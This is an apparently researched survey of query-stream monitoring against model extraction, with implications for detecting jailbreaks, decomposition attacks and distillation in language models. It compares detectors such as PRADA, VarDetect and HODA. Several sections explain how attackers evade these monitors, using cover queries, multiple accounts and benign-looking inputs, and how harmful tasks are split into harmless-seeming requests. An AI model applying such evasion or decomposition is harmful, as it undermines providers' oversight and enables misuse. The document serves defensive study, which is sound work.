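# Detecting model stealing from query patterns, and what it shows about monitoring for jailbreaks

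## Model stealing, jailbreaks and the monitoring of query streams

Model stealing, or model extraction, means using a machine-learning model's answers to queries to build a copy of the model or of one of its abilities. Companies that sell access to a model usually keep it on their own servers. Customers send inputs and receive outputs through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program make requests of another. This arrangement hides the model's parameters, the learned numbers that make it work, from ordinary customers, but it protects the model's behavior much less, because every answer can serve as a training example for another model.

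Since 2018, researchers have tried to detect model stealing from the pattern of queries. Providers of large language models now use the same idea to look for a wider set of problems, including jailbreaks and harmful tasks that a user has split into harmless-looking parts. The attacker usually needs more than one request, and the provider hopes that the requests together reveal an attack that no single request would.

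### How copying works

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls the original the target model, the copy the substitute model, and the attacker's maximum number of queries the query budget. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018), which introduced one of the first detectors, describes the attack as a loop. The attacker sends the target a small set of starting inputs, perhaps a few real photographs, and records the answers to form the first training set. The attacker then picks an architecture and training settings for the substitute and trains it. This first substitute is poor, but the attacker can use it to make synthetic inputs whose answers should be informative, such as inputs close to the boundary where the target switches from one class to another. The attacker sends those to the target, adds the answers to the training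 set and trains the substitute again, repeating the process until the query budget is used up.

How well model stealing works depends on the target. Against a handwritten-digit classifier, Juuti and colleagues started with ten real images per digit and reached 82.9% agreement with the target on held-out images before sending any synthetic queries. After about 100,000 queries, agreement was 97.9%. With a similar number of queries, the highest agreement they reached with a traffic-sign classifier was 62.5%.

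Attackers have good reason to use few queries, because queries cost money, natural inputs may be scarce, and a long stream is easier to notice. Many therefore borrow from active learning, a training method in which the learner picks the examples most worth labeling. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) describes the target model as the oracle in such a scheme, the source that supplies the labels. This selection can also make the attack detectable, because inputs picked for their information content are unlikely to resemble, as a group, the inputs of people who just want answers.

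The loop is largely the same for language models. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) briefly traces model stealing from the first general treatment in 2016, through image classifiers, to the copying of text classifiers in 2020 and the recovery of some parameters of commercial language models in 2024. The usual way to copy a language model is now distillation, which means collecting its answers to many well-chosen prompts and training a smaller model to imitate them. Distillation does not by itself show theft, because it is also a routine and legitimate technique. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that leading AI developers distill their own models to make cheaper versions for customers.

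### One query and a thousand

Single-query detection judges each request alone. This gives it little evidence of model stealing, because extraction queries often come from the same sources as ordinary ones. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, list encyclopedia-like text, reading-comprehension prompts and medical questions among the sources that attackers use. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst with sound statistics and transparent reasoning. Any business might send that prompt, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts would suggest extraction.

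Stream-level detection, also called stateful or batch-level detection, judges many requests together, from one account or from many. This makes small differences between attackers and ordinary users easier to detect. Suppose 5% of ordinary queries concern some narrow subject, and 10% of an attacker's do. One query on that subject doubles the odds that its sender is an attacker, which hardly helps if attackers are rare. But in 1,000 queries, an ordinary user would send about 50 on the subject, with a standard deviation of about 7, while an attacker would send about 100, or roughly seven standard deviations more.

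The calculation makes the detector look better than it is. It assumes that ordinary users all draw at random from the same mix of subjects, but they don't. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, points to homework deadlines that send hundreds of students to the same problems, and to companies whose scripts send near-identical prompts from several accounts. The calculation also assumes that the provider knows which thousand queries belong together. This requires linkage, the ability to tell that requests from different accounts come from the same actor. An attack may go undetected if the provider splits one attacker's requests into several histories, and innocent users may look harmful if it merges the requests of unrelated people.

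For some attacks, no single-query classifier, however good, could replace monitoring of query streams. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies harmful tasks whose parts are things that benign users also ask for. The request is the same in both cases, and the difference is in what the recipient will later combine the answer with, which cannot be determined from the request alone.

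### What providers now look for

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards should refuse. Attackers seldom find one on the first attempt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes the search as a loop in which the attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores the model's responses, and uses the scores to choose and improve the next candidates. This loop resembles the one used in model extraction, which raises the hope that it leaves similar patterns in the attacker's queries.

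Jailbreak methods vary widely in how many queries they send. GCG, a well-known automated method, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to tune a suffix of 20 tokens (word fragments). But GCG needs access to the model's internals, so an attacker would normally run it on a downloaded model, where the provider sees none of the queries. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) allowed only twelve calls to the target model for each of fifty harmful biology questions. One automated jailbreak method still raised the share that Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered correctly from 3% to 35%. Twelve queries give a monitor little of a distribution to analyze. A monitor may do better if it pools the traffic of many users, because attackers reuse variants of a jailbreak across accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) observed this reuse when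 they tested their own monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*.

In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless and combines the answers. The 2025 benchmark assumes an attacker with two models: a strong one with safeguards, and a weak one that will comply with any request but lacks the skill for the whole task. The weak model breaks up the task, the strong one answers the pieces, and the weak one assembles the result. In a real case cited in the benchmark paper, people submitting fraudulent job applications asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions separately. On the benchmark's biology questions, no jailbreak got more than 19% correct answers out of GPT-5, while decomposition got 45 to 51%, depending on the version. The question set is small and the models tested are now old, but the pattern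 makes sense, because strong safeguards against open requests make disguised ones relatively more useful to attackers.

Decomposition is also harder to spot than a jailbreak when prompts are checked one at a time. Brown and colleagues tested Llama-Guard-3-8B, which classifies single prompts as safe or unsafe. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt, it scored the harmful one higher 71% of the time for jailbreaks and 60% for decomposed tasks, compared with 50% for guessing. The stream of queries may also be very short, since the 91 tasks that Sun and colleagues built need about four pieces of functionality each, or 365 in total.

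The remaining kind of misuse is large-scale copying of capabilities. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, defines adversarial distillation as the systematic, unauthorized use of one model's outputs or reasoning to train or improve another. The copier may want only one ability, such as coding or step-by-step reasoning. If the provider means to withhold that ability, copying it is a form of capability elicitation, and a safety problem as well as a commercial one. Anthropic argues that models built this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. The company has an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but a copier who wants only the capability seems to have little reason to copy the refusals.

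Of the three, copying gives a detector the most data. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges in the campaigns it disclosed in February 2026. But a copier can spread the exchanges over thousands of accounts, so a method that detects the campaign from all its traffic may find nothing unusual in any single account.

### Error rates and rare attackers

The detection rate is the share of attacks that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of benign users, conversations or batches that it wrongly flags. Lowering the alarm threshold raises both, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

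Papers also measure detection over different units. Liu and colleagues use windows of 1,500 queries, Brown and colleagues use conversations in their 2026 study, and Khilar uses whole weeks of traffic. A 1% false-alarm rate means about one false alarm every two years if the unit is a week, but 10,000 wrongly refused conversations a day if the unit is a conversation and the service handles a million of them daily.

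Neither rate gives the figure that matters most to whoever reviews the alarms, which is how many of them are right. That depends on the base rate, the share of attackers in the population. Take 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are malicious, and a detector that catches all 100 with a false positive rate of 0.3%. Liu and colleagues report that rate for their own detector, though for windows of traffic and not for accounts. The detector flags the 100 attackers and also 0.3% of the other 999,900 accounts, about 3,000 innocent ones. In symbols, with base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false positive rate *f*:

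share of alarms that are right = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*) = 100 / 3,100 ≈ 3%

For half the alarms to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.01%, thirty times lower.

Axelsson (1999) made this point about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, using the example of a small computer installation that logs a million records a day, about twenty of them traces of an intrusion. Even with perfect detection, the false positive rate had to be 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of the alarms to be right. At that false positive rate, lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% only reduced the share of correct alarms to 58%. Whether such a system is usable therefore depends more on false alarms than on missed attacks. Axelsson expected that staff who mostly see false alarms would soon ignore every alarm.

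How bad this is depends on how the provider responds to an alarm. Banning 3,000 innocent customers to stop 100 attackers would be hard to defend, but sending all 3,100 accounts to a slower, more careful check could be sensible. About 1 in 31 of the accounts flagged by the first detector belongs to an attacker, compared with 1 in 10,000 of all accounts.

### The attacker who knows the defense

An adaptive attacker knows about the defense and changes behavior to get past it. Security researchers treat this attacker as the standard case, following Kerckhoffs' 1883 principle that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies the principle to machine learning and calls tests against non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility" because existing attacks evolved against existing defenses.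 A new defense may stop them by accident, and a small change may be enough to make an attack work again. Under the definition in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), someone constructs an adaptive attack only after the defense is complete, and any later repair to the defense calls for a new attack.

Language-model defenses have held up no better than earlier defenses against adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 of them and broke most with success rates above 90%, although the originally reported rates were near zero for most.

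The toy calculation above gives a rough idea of how an attacker can adapt to evade a query monitor. Suppose that for each useful query the attacker adds a cover query, which serves only to make the stream look ordinary. Collecting the same data now takes 2,000 queries and costs twice as much. About 150 of those queries concern the narrow subject, compared with 100, give or take 10, for an ordinary user, so the gap shrinks from seven standard deviations to five. Spreading the original 1,000 queries over twenty accounts works far better for the attacker. Each account sends about 5 queries on the subject where an ordinary user would send 2 or 3, so no account stands out. To recover the evidence, the provider has to link the accounts or find the group in the traffic as a whole.

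Evasion therefore takes extra effort, and a test that reports only whether it succeeded leaves out how much. A monitor that every determined attacker can pass may still be worth running if passing it makes copying take several times more effort. Secrecy may also help. Carlini and colleagues accept that a defender can keep a small secret, provided it is easy to replace and attackers cannot work it out by querying the system. An alarm threshold is easy to replace, but attackers may well be able to work it out, because every blocked request gives them a hint about where it lies.

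### From image classifiers to language models

Most of the experience with adaptive attackers in this field comes from small models. The more than 100 papers that Oliynyk and colleagues surveyed dealt mainly with classifiers and similar models, and Brown and colleagues observed in 2025 that defenses based on sequences of queries had appeared mostly in computer vision. What can we learn from this work about monitoring language models?

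The arithmetic of rare attackers applies unchanged to jailbreak monitoring, as does the reason for testing against people who know the defense. Other parts of the work on model stealing may not carry over. Pixel differences give a natural distance between two images, but the distance between two prompts depends on which model the defender uses to turn text into numbers. Juuti and colleagues simulated a benign customer by drawing random pictures from a dataset, but a language model's customers write code, do homework and run automated scripts, and their habits change from month to month. Copying an image classifier takes thousands of queries, whereas a decomposition attack may need four.

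Controlled tests give exact rates, but only for traffic the experimenters assembled. Proofs cover every attacker within their assumptions, so their usefulness depends on whether real services meet those assumptions. Reports from deployed systems describe real attackers, but only those the provider noticed.

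## The first detectors and their tests against known attacks

PRADA, the detector that Juuti and colleagues published in 2018, measures how far each new query is from the same client's earlier queries and raises an alarm when the distribution of those distances is unusual. It does not evaluate queries individually. Several later papers tested PRADA against newer attacks, so it has a longer test record than its successors.

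### How PRADA works

PRADA keeps a separate record for each client. When a client sends an image, the target model classifies it as usual, and the detector then takes four steps.

1. It compares the image with a stored set of the client's earlier images that the model put in the same class, and finds the distance to the nearest one. Juuti's team used the Euclidean distance between pixel values.
2. It adds this smallest distance to a running list, which covers all classes.
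3. If the smallest distance exceeds a cutoff for the class, the image joins the stored set. The cutoff is the mean of the distances at which earlier images joined, minus one standard deviation, and it can rise but never fall. The stored set keeps growing, but near-copies of earlier images stay out of it, which saves memory and computing time.
4. Once the list holds more than 100 distances, the detector drops any that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean and tests whether the rest follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If the fit is too poor, it raises an alarm.

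Step four uses the Shapiro-Wilk test, a standard check of normality. It sorts the distances by size, from *x*₍₁₎ to *x*₍ₙ₎, and computes

*W* = (Σ *a*ᵢ*x*₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)²

where *x̄* is the mean distance and the constants *a*ᵢ come from the values one would expect in a sorted sample from a normal distribution. *W* lies between 0 and 1, and a value near 1 means a close fit. PRADA raises its alarm when *W* falls below a threshold, the only setting the provider has to choose. Multiplying every distance by the same number leaves *W* unchanged, so PRADA responds to the shape of the distribution and not to whether the queries lie close together or far apart.

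Juuti and colleagues expected benign traffic to pass because the distance between two random points in a bounded space, such as a cube, is almost normally distributed. Images occupy a bounded space, since every pixel has a lowest and a highest value, and the researchers thought an ordinary client's images would behave much like random points in it. The attacks of the time often made their synthetic images by shifting an earlier image by a step of fixed size, so the distances piled up at a few values, which appeared as spikes in the histograms.

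This argument has a gap, because the geometric result concerns the distance between two random points, while PRADA records the smallest of many distances, which has no particular reason to be normal. The real support for the method is that the histograms of benign test data looked close to normal. The team also chose the Shapiro-Wilk test from three candidates because it best separated their benign queries from their attacks, which fitted the detector slightly to the attacks it would face.

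### What PRADA caught and missed

The tests used one classifier for handwritten digits and one for 43 kinds of traffic sign. Each simulated benign client sent 6,000 images drawn at random from a single source. Each classifier had three sources: its own dataset, another dataset of the same kind (US postal digits or Belgian traffic signs), and pictures made of random pixels. There were five clients per source, or 30 in all. The researchers split each client's stream into 120 chunks of 50 queries and counted each chunk with at least one alarm as a false positive.

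They ran four attacks. The Tramèr attack sends random points and then searches along the lines between them for the boundary between classes. The Papernot attack shifts real images step by step toward the nearest boundary. The team devised the other two attacks, T-RND and COLOR. T-RND shifts images toward a randomly chosen class, and COLOR randomly changes their color channels. The table lists how many queries each attack had sent when PRADA detected it.

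| Classifier and threshold | False positive rate | Tramèr | Papernot | T-RND | COLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.95 | 0.0% | 5,560 | 120 | 140 | not run |
| Digits, 0.96 | 0.0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | not run |
| Traffic signs, 0.87 | 0.0% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 550 |
| Traffic signs, 0.90 | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 480 |
| Traffic signs, 0.94 | 0.1% (without image sequences) | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

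Most of these detections came soon after the attacker changed method. On digits, the Papernot and T-RND attackers sent 100 real images before any synthetic ones. PRADA can only test for an attack once it has more than 100 distances, so an alarm at query 120 is close to the earliest possible. The Tramèr attack switched from random points to its line search after 5,000 queries, and on digits the alarm came 560 queries later.

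Even an early alarm can come after the attacker has built a fairly accurate copy. With the 100 real digit images, the T-RND attacker had already built one that agreed with the target more than 80% of the time. The alarm was more useful on traffic signs, because real images alone gave only 32.0% agreement.

The false positive rate of zero on digits is based on 15 clients. If those clients fairly represented all customers, the true rate could still be as high as 18% of clients, at 95% confidence. Treating the 1,800 chunks as independent tests would lower that limit to about 0.17%, but chunks from the same client share a history and so are not independent. Both limits are far above the 0.01% needed in the earlier example of rare attackers.

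PRADA missed T-RND on traffic signs at two of the three thresholds. Juuti and colleagues used large steps in this attack because they made the copy more useful for designing images that fool the target. The resulting distances between queries happened to match those between natural traffic-sign images, although nobody had tried to hide the attack. The paper's summary accurately reports that PRADA detects all *prior* attacks with no false positives, but T-RND was a new attack introduced in the same paper.

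Raising the threshold to 0.94 caught T-RND but set off many false alarms for one plausible kind of customer. A self-driving car would photograph the same sign repeatedly as it approached, so the team also simulated a client that sent 207 sequences of 30 such pictures. Pictures within a sequence are close together and pictures from different sequences are far apart, so the distances are far from normally distributed. The 0.1% in the table leaves out these clients. On traffic signs, none of the three thresholds caught every attack while letting this kind of customer through. The team acknowledged that PRADA might not be reliable enough to deploy everywhere.

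### Other detectors and what they measure

*Fraternal Twins* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck, 2017) introduced a detector of this kind before PRADA. It borrowed a defense from digital watermarking, the practice of hiding an ownership mark in an image or recording, and applied it to decision trees. A decision tree passes an input through a series of simple questions until it reaches a "leaf", which holds the answer. A known attack copies a tree exactly by using binary search to locate the borders of each leaf, repeatedly halving the interval in which a border must lie.

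Quiring's team drew a narrow margin along the borders of each leaf and measured the share of queries that fell inside it, averaged over all leaves. A share above 0.3 set off the alarm. They tested this on five small public datasets, using half of each to build the tree and the other half to simulate an honest user, whose share never exceeded 0.2. Without the defense, the attack recovered every leaf. When the service blocked the attacker at the alarm, the attacker had recovered between 9% and 20% of the leaves. On the largest dataset, about wine quality, the service blocked the attacker after 978 queries, while the full attack needed 9,615.

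In *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*, Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021) compared a client's queries with the provider's training data instead of with one another. Their detector, VarDetect, uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers called its latent representation. They trained it to put the training images in one region of the latent space and noisy versions of the same images in another, so they needed no examples of attacks. VarDetect keeps each client's latest 100 queries and measures how far their distribution in this space is from that of the training data.

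The tests of VarDetect used classifiers for clothing, house numbers and traffic signs. Some simulated benign clients sent ordinary test images, and others sent images from classes absent from the model's training data, such as new kinds of traffic sign. The attackers sent random noise, altered versions of real images, or unrelated photographs of the kind anyone can find online. At a threshold of 0.5, VarDetect flagged all three types of attacker and neither type of benign client on all three classifiers. At 1.0, it missed the attackers using unrelated photographs on two of the classifiers but still caught the other two types.

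Pal and colleagues then used VarDetect to block clients automatically, at the stricter threshold of 0.25. With a budget of 100,000 queries, an attacker using unrelated photographs could copy the undefended traffic-sign classifier to 94% accuracy, and blocking cut this to 7%. Blocking was much less effective against an attacker using altered real images, whose copy of the clothing classifier still reached 75.5%, down from 84.7%, presumably because the copy had already learned a lot from the first few real images. The experiment could not show how often the stricter threshold would block benign clients with unusual queries, since all its benign clients sent ordinary test images. In the earlier test, a threshold of 0.25 had flagged the benign clients with unfamiliar classes on two of the three classifiers.

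*SEAT* (Zhang, Chen and Wagner, 2021) looks for queries that are too similar to one another. Attacks such as Papernot's send many slightly altered versions of the same image. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, SEAT uses a similarity encoder, a network that turns images into numbers so that similar images end up close together. The encoder went through adversarial training, which exposes a network to deliberately altered inputs so that small alterations do not mislead it. Relying on similarity ties SEAT closely to one family of attacks, because an attacker whose images are all different sends no near-duplicates for it to find.

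*HODA* (Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues, 2022) measures how hard each image is for the target model to classify. During training, a model's labels for easy images settle early, while its labels for hard ones keep changing. The provider saves copies of the model from 5 or 11 points in its training and runs every query through all of them. An image is easy if the copies agree from the start, and hard if the label settles only near the end. The provider does not need to know the correct label.

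Most ordinary images are easy for a model trained on similar ones, but few attack images are. HODA therefore counts how many of a client's images fall at each level of hardness and compares these counts with the usual counts for ordinary images. The threshold is the largest deviation in 40,000 random batches of ordinary images, so setting it requires no attack data either. The detector stores only 5 or 11 whole numbers per client, but the provider has to run 5 or 11 models for every query.

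Sadeghzadeh and colleagues tested HODA on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories, with 10,000 simulated attackers for each of four attacks. Using 11 saved models and 100 queries per client, HODA caught every attacker and wrongly flagged 0.02% of 10,000 simulated benign users. The trial was far larger than PRADA's, but all the benign users for a given classifier drew from the same 6,000 test images, and the threshold came from the other 4,000 images in that test set. The 0.02% is therefore a precise estimate for only one of the many types of customer that real services have.

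### Attacks that got past PRADA by accident

In Knockoff Nets, an attack that Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz introduced in 2019, the attacker sends the target a large public collection of photographs related to its task and trains a copy on the answers. The attack needs no synthetic images. When Sadeghzadeh and colleagues used it against their CIFAR-10 classifier, which was 94% accurate, 50,000 queries produced copies that were 79% to 80% accurate. Attacks that altered a few real images produced copies that were only 41% to 43% accurate.

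PRADA did well against the weaker attacks but almost entirely missed the stronger one. The next table gives detection rates from the same experiments on the CIFAR-10 classifier. The ranges cover two attacks of each type.

| Detector | Queries examined | Altered real images | Natural photographs (Knockoff Nets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| PRADA | 500 | 94–97% | 2–4% |
| VarDetect | 100 | 100% | 1–17% |
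| VarDetect | 500 | 100% | 74–100% |
| HODA, 11 saved models | 100 | 100% | 100% |

This comparison comes from the paper that introduced HODA, and a different choice of thresholds would have changed some of the numbers. The AUC does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that the detector rates a random attack stream as more suspicious than a random benign one, so guessing gives 50%. For PRADA with 500 queries, the AUC against Knockoff Nets was 77% to 86% on the CIFAR-10 classifier, so the distances did carry some information, though too little to catch many attackers without also flagging benign users. On the CIFAR-100 classifier, with 1,000 queries, the AUC was 13% to 28%, which means that PRADA usually rated attackers as less suspicious than benign users.

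Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *D-ADD*, reran PRADA against natural images on five classifiers and found similarly uneven results. The AUC was between 42% and 63% on three of them, and 86% and 98% on the other two. The results depended as much on the benign clients as on the attacker. With the same attack on a digit classifier, PRADA's AUC was 35% when benign clients sent all ten digits and 97% when they sent only three.

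Juuti and colleagues had openly assumed that attackers have few natural images, so they must make synthetic ones and they control the distances between them. Knockoff Nets breaks this assumption by using a large collection of natural photos. These all come from one source, as a benign client's images do, so the distances between them need not form spikes. Deliberately disguising an attack from PRADA takes several times as many queries, but Knockoff Nets needs no extra queries to get the same protection.

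*ES Attack* (Yuan, Ding and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that uses no real images. It starts from random noise and then follows the usual loop, adjusting new noise images in each round until the current substitute gives them labels chosen in advance. People cannot recognize anything in the resulting images, but when the attack targeted a digit classifier that was 99% accurate, it produced a copy that was 92% accurate.

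Yuan and colleagues ran PRADA on 300,000 of these images, from the first five of the attack's 200 rounds against a digit classifier, and it flagged none of them. The run took about 33 hours, or roughly two and a half images a second, which they considered too slow for a commercial service.

Their explanation is that the images all started from the same kind of noise and so lie too close together for PRADA to detect. Closeness alone cannot be the reason, because *W* does not change when all the distances shrink in proportion. A more likely reason is that a single process made all the images, so their distances form a distribution with a single smooth peak. PRADA caught the older attacks when they switched from one kind of image to another, which the ES Attack never does. There was a hint of this in the original PRADA tests, which used streams of random pixels as *benign* clients that passed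 easily.

PRADA's result might differ in later rounds, when the images have moved further from noise. Copying the digit classifier also takes about 120 million queries, which would have cost about $30,000 at Amazon's prices at the time. A provider that counted queries would have noticed the attack long before it finished, unless the attacker spread the queries over many accounts.

### Whether copying requires the pattern

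Tests against known attacks can show that those attacks leave a recognizable pattern, so a provider can expect to catch people who run published attack code unchanged. But the tests can't show that copying a model *requires* the pattern. The inventors of the early attacks had no reason to avoid it, and T-RND's step size, which was chosen for an unrelated purpose, happened to remove it.

Showing that an attacker cannot avoid the pattern requires an argument about how the attack works. Quiring and colleagues had one only for binary search, which cannot locate a border without sending many queries close to it. They note that an attacker can also scatter queries over the whole input space and train a substitute on the answers. The copy is then approximate instead of exact, but this attack doesn't require queries to cluster near the borders.

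VarDetect and HODA rely on the assumption that attackers lack images like those in the training data and must send queries that look different. Mei and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that anyone with enough of the right images could train a comparable model without stealing one. This seems to overlook that training a classifier also takes labels, which are often the expensive part. A company with a million unlabeled photographs of traffic signs could have good reason to copy a traffic-sign classifier, and its queries would look just like the training data.

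## Tests with attackers who change their queries

The attackers in the tests described so far did not try to hide. An attacker who knows about the detector can add cover queries, choose attack queries that resemble benign ones, slow down, or spread the attack over several accounts. But cover queries cost money, benign-looking queries may be less useful for training the copy, delay makes the copy less valuable, and the attacker has to open the extra accounts and keep them from looking related. The papers that introduced the early detectors mostly measured how much cover queries cost. They studied benign-looking queries less, and delay and extra accounts hardly at all.

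### The arithmetic of dilution

If a share *p* of the attacker's stream is cover traffic, only 1 − *p* of it is useful. An attacker who wants *N* useful answers therefore has to send

total queries = *N* / (1 − *p*)

An attack needs twice as many queries in total when 50% of them are cover queries, four times as many at 75%, ten times at 90%, twenty times at 95% and a hundred times at 99%. Papers often give the extra queries as a percentage of the attack queries, so they report 90% cover as an overhead of 900%.

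The defender can respond to cover traffic by examining longer streams. The difference between the attacker's stream and an ordinary one is proportional to the share of attack queries, while random variation shrinks only with the square root of the number of queries. Offsetting a tenfold dilution therefore takes a stream about a hundred times longer.

A longer record helps only up to a point, because real customers differ from one another in lasting ways that it does not average out. Once the attacker dilutes the attack queries enough, the attacker's stream will differ less from a typical customer's than many honest customers' streams do, and more data will not help.

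### What cover queries cost

Juuti and colleagues simulated an attacker who knows exactly how PRADA works, including its secret threshold. The attacker adds cover queries until the distances between queries look normally distributed again.

| Attack | Digits: attack + cover queries | Total cost | Traffic signs: attack + cover queries | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot | 1,600 + 14,274 | 9.9 times | 6,680 + 41,160 | 7.2 times |
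| T-RND | 1,600 + 4,764 | 4.0 times | 6,680 + 19,986 | 4.0 times |
| Tramèr | 10,000 + 79,980 | 9.0 times | 10,000 + 99,990 | 11.0 times |
| COLOR | not run | – | 6,680 + 39,972 | 7.0 times |

The overhead ranges from 300% to 1,000%, but no one made these cover queries. The team picked distances that would let the stream pass and counted how many cover queries that would take. A real cover query has to be an image that the target puts in the right class and that lies at the right distance from the client's earlier images. The team tried several simple ways of making such images from random noise or from natural images with noise added, and none of them evaded PRADA. In one variant, the search stalled after about 50 images because each further image required trying thousands of candidates. The team therefore calls its figures a lower bound.

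These figures are a lower bound only for an attacker who runs these attacks unchanged and hides them among cover queries. The T-RND figure for traffic signs, for example, applies only at the strictest of the three thresholds. At the other two, PRADA missed T-RND anyway, so the attacker needed no cover queries.

To test VarDetect, Pal and colleagues mixed attack queries with ordinary test images so that the attack made up 5%, 15% or 25% of the stream. At 5%, VarDetect missed the attackers on the clothing classifier. At 15%, it caught every attacker except the one who sent unrelated photographs to the traffic-sign classifier, and at 25% it caught that one too.

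The paper concludes that VarDetect multiplies the number of queries an attacker needs by 4 to 6.67, which looks too low for most of the attackers. If VarDetect catches an attack that makes up 15% of the stream, the attacker has to go below 15% and so needs more than 6.67 times as many queries. An attack at 5% succeeded, so 20 times as many queries is enough, at least on the clothing classifier. Only the attacker who used unrelated photographs against the traffic sign classifier fits the stated range.

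It is also unclear how many false alarms come with this protection, because the main text gives the threshold for these results as 0.25 and the appendix gives it as 0.5. VarDetect flagged no benign clients at 0.5, but it flagged at least one at 0.25.

Sadeghzadeh and colleagues tested HODA against an attacker who used 1,000 ordinary images as cover, repeating them when they ran out. HODA caught nearly all the diluted attacks if it could examine enough queries, with a false positive rate below 0.2%. The exception was Knockoff Nets, the attack that uses natural photographs, against the CIFAR-10 classifier. When 90% of the queries were cover, HODA could not reliably detect this attack even from 4,000 queries, the longest stream the dataset allowed.

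The team expects that longer streams would have worked, and the square-root argument supports this. HODA needed about 100 queries to catch the undiluted attack, so it should need about 10,000 when 90% of the queries are cover. By then the attacker would have collected about 1,000 useful answers from that one account. The test is hard to translate to a real service because the attacker had only 1,000 ordinary images, and in a stream of 4,000 queries it sent each one three or four times. A simple check for duplicates would catch that, but a real attacker might have more images.

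The decision-tree detector is harder to evade with cover queries because it averages over all the leaves of the tree, so the attacker has to send believable queries to nearly every leaf. Quiring and colleagues tested an attacker who sent 40 cover queries with random values for each attack query, making about 98% of all queries cover. The attacker recovered the whole tree for only one of the five datasets, the smallest. On the largest, about wine quality, the attacker sent 37,406 queries and recovered 11% of the leaves before the detector blocked access, no more than an attacker recovered without cover queries.

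The attacker did much better when it knew part of the training data and used it as cover. With half of the training data and the same 40 cover queries per attack query, it copied all five trees completely. On wine quality, five cover queries per attack query were enough to copy the whole tree, for a total of six times as many queries as the original attack. With random data as cover, the attacker made 41 times as many queries as the original attack and copied only a ninth of that tree.

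### When cover is also training data

Knowing what ordinary queries look like seems to matter more than how many cover queries the attacker can send. But data that makes good cover usually makes good training data as well. The formula above treats cover queries as wasted, even though the target answers them and the attacker can train on those answers.

Answers to ordinary queries may even be more useful to an attacker than answers to attack queries. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) ran several extraction attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier. Knockoff Nets used 30,000 images from a related dataset and produced a copy that was 87.8% accurate. Another attack sent only 8,000 queries, all ordinary images of the kind the classifier was built for, and produced a copy that was 91.7% accurate. It used MixMatch, a method of learning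 from a mixture of labeled and unlabeled examples, and also trained on another 8,000 images that the attacker never sent.

Attackers with plenty of ordinary images therefore have little need for suspicious queries, while those with none cannot convincingly hide suspicious queries among ordinary ones. The dilution figures mainly apply to attackers who have some ordinary images but not plenty, such as the one with 1,000 in the HODA test.

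### Making the attack queries look benign

Attackers who change the attack queries themselves don't need to send extra queries to hide them, but the new queries may be less informative. Juuti's team noted that a well-chosen step size would let the Papernot and T-RND attacks evade PRADA, though the resulting copy of the model might be worse.

Pal and colleagues tested VarDetect against an attacker with full access to the network that turns images into latent representations. The attacker adjusted each attack image up to 5,000 times to move its representation toward those of benign images. They reported that VarDetect still caught the altered images at every step size tested.

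This result is a reason to doubt the attack before trusting the detector. The method as described does not limit how much an image may change, so an attacker could always succeed by turning it into an ordinary image. If 5,000 adjustments with full access to the detector did not achieve even that, the search method was probably poor.

Sadeghzadeh and colleagues argued, without running an experiment, that an attacker with no ordinary images cannot tell which images are easy for the target model, because only the provider has the saved copies of the model that HODA uses to measure this. But their paper cites evidence that different neural networks learn images in much the same order. If so, an attacker could get a rough idea of which images are easy by training another network. Easy images are rare in unrelated collections, so the attacker would have to sort through many images to find enough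 easy ones, using computing time that the provider neither sees nor charges for.

### Who designed the attacks

Each detector's developers also designed the adaptive attacks against it. They know the system best, and several teams openly reported failures. But developers who have just built a detector have little reason to keep looking for ways to beat it once their first few ideas have failed.

This matters because we learn more from an evasion that works than from one that fails. A successful evasion puts an upper limit on the resources needed to get past the detector. A failure shows only that this particular attack failed, and one that needs fewer resources may still work. The attackers VarDetect missed at 5% are useful evidence of such a limit, but we learn much less from the failed attempt to disguise individual images.

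A designer's estimate of how hard a defense is to evade can be far off. PRADA estimated that evading its detector would take four to eleven times the original number of queries, but Knockoff Nets nearly always got past it on CIFAR-10 without any cover queries. The estimate assumed that the attacker would keep using the attacks PRADA was built to catch. The language-model defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke had also done well in their designers' tests. Determined outsiders would probably find easier ways past HODA and VarDetect too, though none of the papers discussed here includes such a test.

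### When the price deters

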